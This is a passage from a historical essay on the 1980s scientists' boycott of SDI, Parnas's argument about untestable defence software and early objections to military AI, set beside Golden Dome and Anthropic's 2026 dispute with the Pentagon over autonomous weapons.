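The United States is now building Golden Dome, a missile defence that will again include interceptors in orbit. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and nine companies are developing its command software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March 2026 that a live demonstration had shown the software to be "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems. He expected an operational capability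 by 2028. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large-scale tests followed that summer and concentrated on the software and the links between sensors and weapons.

Golden Dome's developers have experience with related software in real battles, which SDI's developers lacked. In written testimony to Congress in 2026, Lieutenant General Collins described how the Missile Defense Agency's command software links the AEGIS, THAAD and Patriot defences. As background, he cited Iran's missile attacks, including more than 200 missiles fired at Israel on 1 October 2024 and further attacks in June 2025 and March 2026. Operators can learn from each attack and repair the software before the next, much as Parnas said people come to trust programs. Collins described the attacks as defeated, but some missiles got through in 2024 and 2025, and a nuclear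 defence could not allow many such misses. These battles also do not test interceptors in orbit or the software that would have to direct them against a large nuclear attack.

That software would also have to act with less human help as an attack grew. Guetlein said in September 2026 that people could approve every decision in peacetime, but that the system could move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerated. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes him and concludes that nobody would have time to decide on each shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think that its hardest problem is how it will make these decisions, and that people have said too little about this. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders also expect artificial intelligence to play a key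 role in the command system.

It is unclear how much independent scrutiny Golden Dome's tests will receive. The Eastport group wanted outsiders to check SDI's simulations whenever possible. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said he did so partly because the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's testing.

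## The boycott of SDI research and later refusals over military AI

Parnas resigned alone, but by mid-1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had promised not to take SDI money. In *Discursive Choices*, Slayton studies their boycott as a social movement that crossed the boundary between science and politics. The boycott raised a question Parnas had tried to avoid, which was whether experts who refuse to work on a weapon are reporting a technical finding or taking a political side. The question came up again in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

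### The pledge

In the spring of 1985 SDIO sought to recruit university researchers and received about 3,000 inquiries. Its briefing paper for applicants called the academic response immediate and overwhelming, which spurred opponents to organise. From May, a postdoctoral researcher, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, led a campaign against SDI grants at Cornell. Physics Today reported that they started circulating a petition among the faculty in mid-June. In the passage that the magazine printed, the signers declared that SDI depended on individual scientists and engineers, who could help to halt it by not taking part. The passage did not mention whether a missile defence could work.

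Faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois then developed a joint pledge and circulated it nationally. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018), a teaching case on research ethics, reprints the full text. The signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous". They said that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was "not technically feasible", and that a more limited one would only speed up the arms race and endanger arms control. They also feared for academic freedom, because SDI officials conceded that any successful unclassified project might become classified. They argued that even researchers who opposed SDI would help it gain political acceptance by taking part. They therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

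The signers made a stronger technical claim than Parnas's careful one. They said outright that nobody could build a good enough defence, and they did not mention software. They also rejected a limited defence meant only to make Soviet planners unsure of success, a case to which his argument applies less well. They based that rejection on how they expected the Soviet Union to respond, which no result in physics or computing could settle.

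The pledge spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that it had reached more than 40 campuses by October, and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including the prominent physicists Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson. Wright counted 59 physics departments where a majority had signed.

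Engineers were more divided. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985, but that the petition had gained less support among the engineers. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. The petition totals also don't show what share of all American scientists opposed SDI, since they count only those who signed.

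Some computer scientists at Berkeley wrote their own version of the national pledge. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* reproduces this refusal with eight signatures, including those of the theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum. Much of the wording is the same, but the Berkeley group called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise" and said only that a reliable defence was not feasible "in the foreseeable future". Scientists at government and industrial laboratories joined the protest in June 1986 with *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*, objecting that the administration was giving a false impression of almost unanimous support for SDI.

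### Arguing as scientists

The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of the ethics of such petitions, points out that anyone who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so privately. It also raises the question of whether the public would read the signatures as the political sentiment of some professionals or as a professional opinion on a political issue.

Slayton's term "discursive choices" refers to the choices people make about how to speak. People make these choices themselves, but their professions and institutions have already shaped the options. The pledge's signers, for example, wrote "as working scientists and engineers" when they could have written as citizens or voters. This gave their refusal an authority that other opponents of SDI lacked, and it turned an ordinary decision about research grants into a public act. It also exposed them to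 a demand for scientific proof, including proof of their claims about Soviet behaviour and arms control.

Slayton argues more broadly that ways of speaking both enabled and constrained the scientists, whereas earlier research on communication between experts and the public had tended to find one or the other. She argues that the boycotters challenged how universities and the military worked together but also shaped their new public identities to fit existing institutions. The pledge is consistent with this, since signing it did not mean giving up other military funding.

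Some critics of the boycott shared the signers' doubts about SDI. Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency, was deeply concerned about its goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. Others thought the moral argument favoured the research. The Christian Science Monitor's *Against research?* described refusing to build a "killer weapon" as understandable, but not boycotting research on a non-nuclear shield. After a seminar in Washington in November 1985, scientists and others signed a rival statement that called defence "morally preferable" to relying on offensive weapons alone.

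In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton finds that physicists reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws, while the arguments of computing professionals "remained fragmented between theory and practice". She argues in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that computer experts persuaded people by appealing to common sense, since many people had seen a computer crash and could easily doubt that a far larger system would work the first time. In the missile defence debate of the late 1960s, officials could dismiss such warnings as pessimism. According to *Who Speaks for Science?*, Kanakia's report on one of Slayton's talks, computer experts had gained enough standing as scientists by the 1980s to sit on more of the Pentagon's panels, which is why Parnas's resignation from one of them was news.

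### The dispute over motive

In 1985 Parnas tried to keep politics out of his case, writing that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments". He was openly political in his January 1987 interview with Peace Magazine. He said that SDI would stimulate the production of more nuclear weapons, that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, and that he wanted no more contracts with the American military. He also said that SDI's claims were so ridiculous that they had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself". By his own account, SDI changed his politics, although he was looking back after a year and a half of public argument.

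Parnas had also come to describe his refusal as a professional duty, and he titled his *Abacus* article *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. Parnas (1987) made a similar case to German computer scientists in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I do not work on SDI"). On this view, an engineer who believes a project cannot do what its sponsors promise should not take their money, whatever the engineer thinks of nuclear strategy.

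CPSR mixed technical reasons with political ones. Its chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, for instance, prepared a paper on unreliable computers for a symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were misusing their authority. In a draft letter dated 31 July 1985, with the addressee's name left blank, McCarthy (1985) wrote that they were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. His working notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), contain an earlier version of the letter, name Parnas and CPSR, and give the addresses of two members of Congress. In *RISKS-1.10*, an issue of an email digest on the dangers of computing, Neumann (1985) printed a post in which McCarthy said he had written to three congressmen. Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of SDI, had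 suggested that he write to them. McCarthy mentioned only the technical point of those letters in his post, so it does not confirm that the accusation reached Congress.

On a Stanford bulletin board, McCarthy openly accused the critics of "claiming an authority they do not possess". He wrote that no accepted principle of computer science showed that a particular program could not be written and debugged, but admitted he did not know the literature on software engineering. Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticised something he had not read. Parnas was defending "a much weaker and safer position", which was that nobody could know the program had been debugged. Neumann (1985) reprinted the exchange in *RISKS-1.2*.

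This answers McCarthy's technical point, but McCarthy had some reason for his reading. Another text in his files, *Statement on SDI* (1985), quotes the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who told the journal *Science* that the software problems "doom it to failure". Parnas had sometimes gone as far in his own essays. But McCarthy's strongest evidence was weaker than he thought. He wrote in the draft letter that AT&T's 50-million-line switching software had worked well from the moment it went into operation, while the telephone designers who wrote to Congress described much less reliable starts.

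Motive has no bearing on whether Parnas's argument is sound. If nobody could test the defence realistically, that was true for supporters and opponents alike. The panel he had left seems to have agreed. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who visited in August 1985, reported that the minutes of its latest meeting described the critics as an unpaid "red team" useful for finding weak points.

Peter Karp, who defended CPSR on the same bulletin board, pointed out that theory could not show whether a proof of such software was possible. The practical question was how likely experienced programmers thought the software was to be good enough, and he accepted that their answers would be subjective. When people have to take an expert's judgement on trust, they can reasonably discount it if the expert has a stake in the answer, and both sides had stakes. McCarthy hoped that SDI would work. Parnas said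 that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real had told him the program was good for their laboratories. He gave up a paid place on the panel and expected to lose his military contracts, though to his surprise he did not lose them immediately.

### Objections to AI in weapons in the 1980s

These critics of SDI also worried about the Strategic Computing Program, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had announced in 1983. The programme was to apply artificial intelligence to weapons, and its planned demonstrations included a self-driving vehicle and a battle-management system for the Navy. In a 1984 assessment of the programme, the CPSR members Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI systems, like other computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not anticipate. They opposed using such systems for decisions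 in which a mistake could be devastating.

Jacky's *Atlantic* article on SDI also explained artificial intelligence to general readers, and in 1987 he published a long chapter on Strategic Computing that criticised its advocates in the Pentagon and its defenders among computer scientists. He groups both pieces with his arguments against AI in weapons in his online collection, so he clearly regards the objection to SDI's software as part of a wider objection to military AI. The two programmes also overlapped. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that no human programmer could write the defence's software and that new AI systems would have to write and debug it.

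In February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued the Secretary of Defense with CPSR's advice and endorsement. He argued that the United States was able to launch nuclear missiles on an electronic warning, before anyone had confirmed an attack. He asked the court to rule this unconstitutional in peacetime, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Unlike the objection from Ornstein and his colleagues, Johnson's could not have been resolved by better software, because it concerned who had the right to decide.

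### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the best AI systems of the day were not reliable enough to power such weapons, and that supplying them would put American troops and civilians at risk. But he thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

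The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. But he said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

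Parnell's answer was about authority and did not dispute Amodei's judgement of the technology. The Pentagon could have accepted that the models were unreliable and still insisted that its own officials should decide when a weapon was good enough to use. Those officials work under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

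Like the boycotters, Anthropic gave both technical and political reasons, since it objected to mass surveillance because of civil liberties as well as what AI could do. Amodei did not mention SDI or Parnas in his statement, and the resemblance is not evidence that the earlier episode influenced him.

### How far SDI is a precedent

Parnas's argument depended on specific features of a nuclear missile defence, and most autonomous weapons share only some of them. The biggest difference is that an army can test an autonomous drone against realistic targets hundreds of times, then use a few drones in combat and study the results. Even in 1985 some programmers thought Parnas asked too much of testing. Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, pointed out that nobody could fully test it without blowing up a missile on purpose. He still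 considered the risk of failure acceptably low, though his system did not have to work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

An autonomous weapon does face such an enemy. Soldiers can change their camouflage, use decoys or jam signals once they have seen how the weapon behaves, so good results in one month may be weak evidence of how it will perform in the next. This freedom to adapt is the part of Parnas's argument that applies best to autonomous weapons. Slayton makes a related point about modern missile defences in *Arguments that Count*, in a passage quoted by Cimbala (2014) in *Review Essay (No. 21)*. She writes that they face fewer missiles than in the Cold War but "greater informational complexity", with more kinds of threat from more places.

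Programmers can usually repair a drone's software between missions, though, an opportunity SDI's programmers would not have had. This helps less if thousands of drones run the same model and go into action on the same day, because a shared fault could affect all of them before anyone noticed it.

The time available for human control varies more in military AI than it did in SDI. A person may have minutes to check a drone's target, and the main obstacle may be a jammed radio link. Against incoming missiles, a person may have only seconds, and human operators may still miss an error. Kanakia's report attributes two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war to faults in the Patriot missile defence system, which had human operators.

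Parnas most feared a defence that let nuclear warheads through, whereas Amodei worried about weapons that would endanger troops and civilians. An error by one of these weapons would usually kill far fewer people than a failed missile defence, but it could happen on any mission. An army that accepts a small error rate in each attack therefore accepts more wrongful deaths as it makes more attacks.

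These differences make Amodei's objection easier to overcome than Parnas's. Parnas did not expect twenty years of research to change his conclusion. Amodei was judging the models of early 2026 and wanted to help improve them, so evidence from later models and better tests could remove his technical reason for refusing. Until then, a refusal by one supplier does not keep AI out of weapons if another takes its place. Moore had a similar worry about SDI in 1985. He expected that some computer system would eventually receive "life-and-death authority over the entire planet" and feared that less able programmers would build it if the best ones stayed away.
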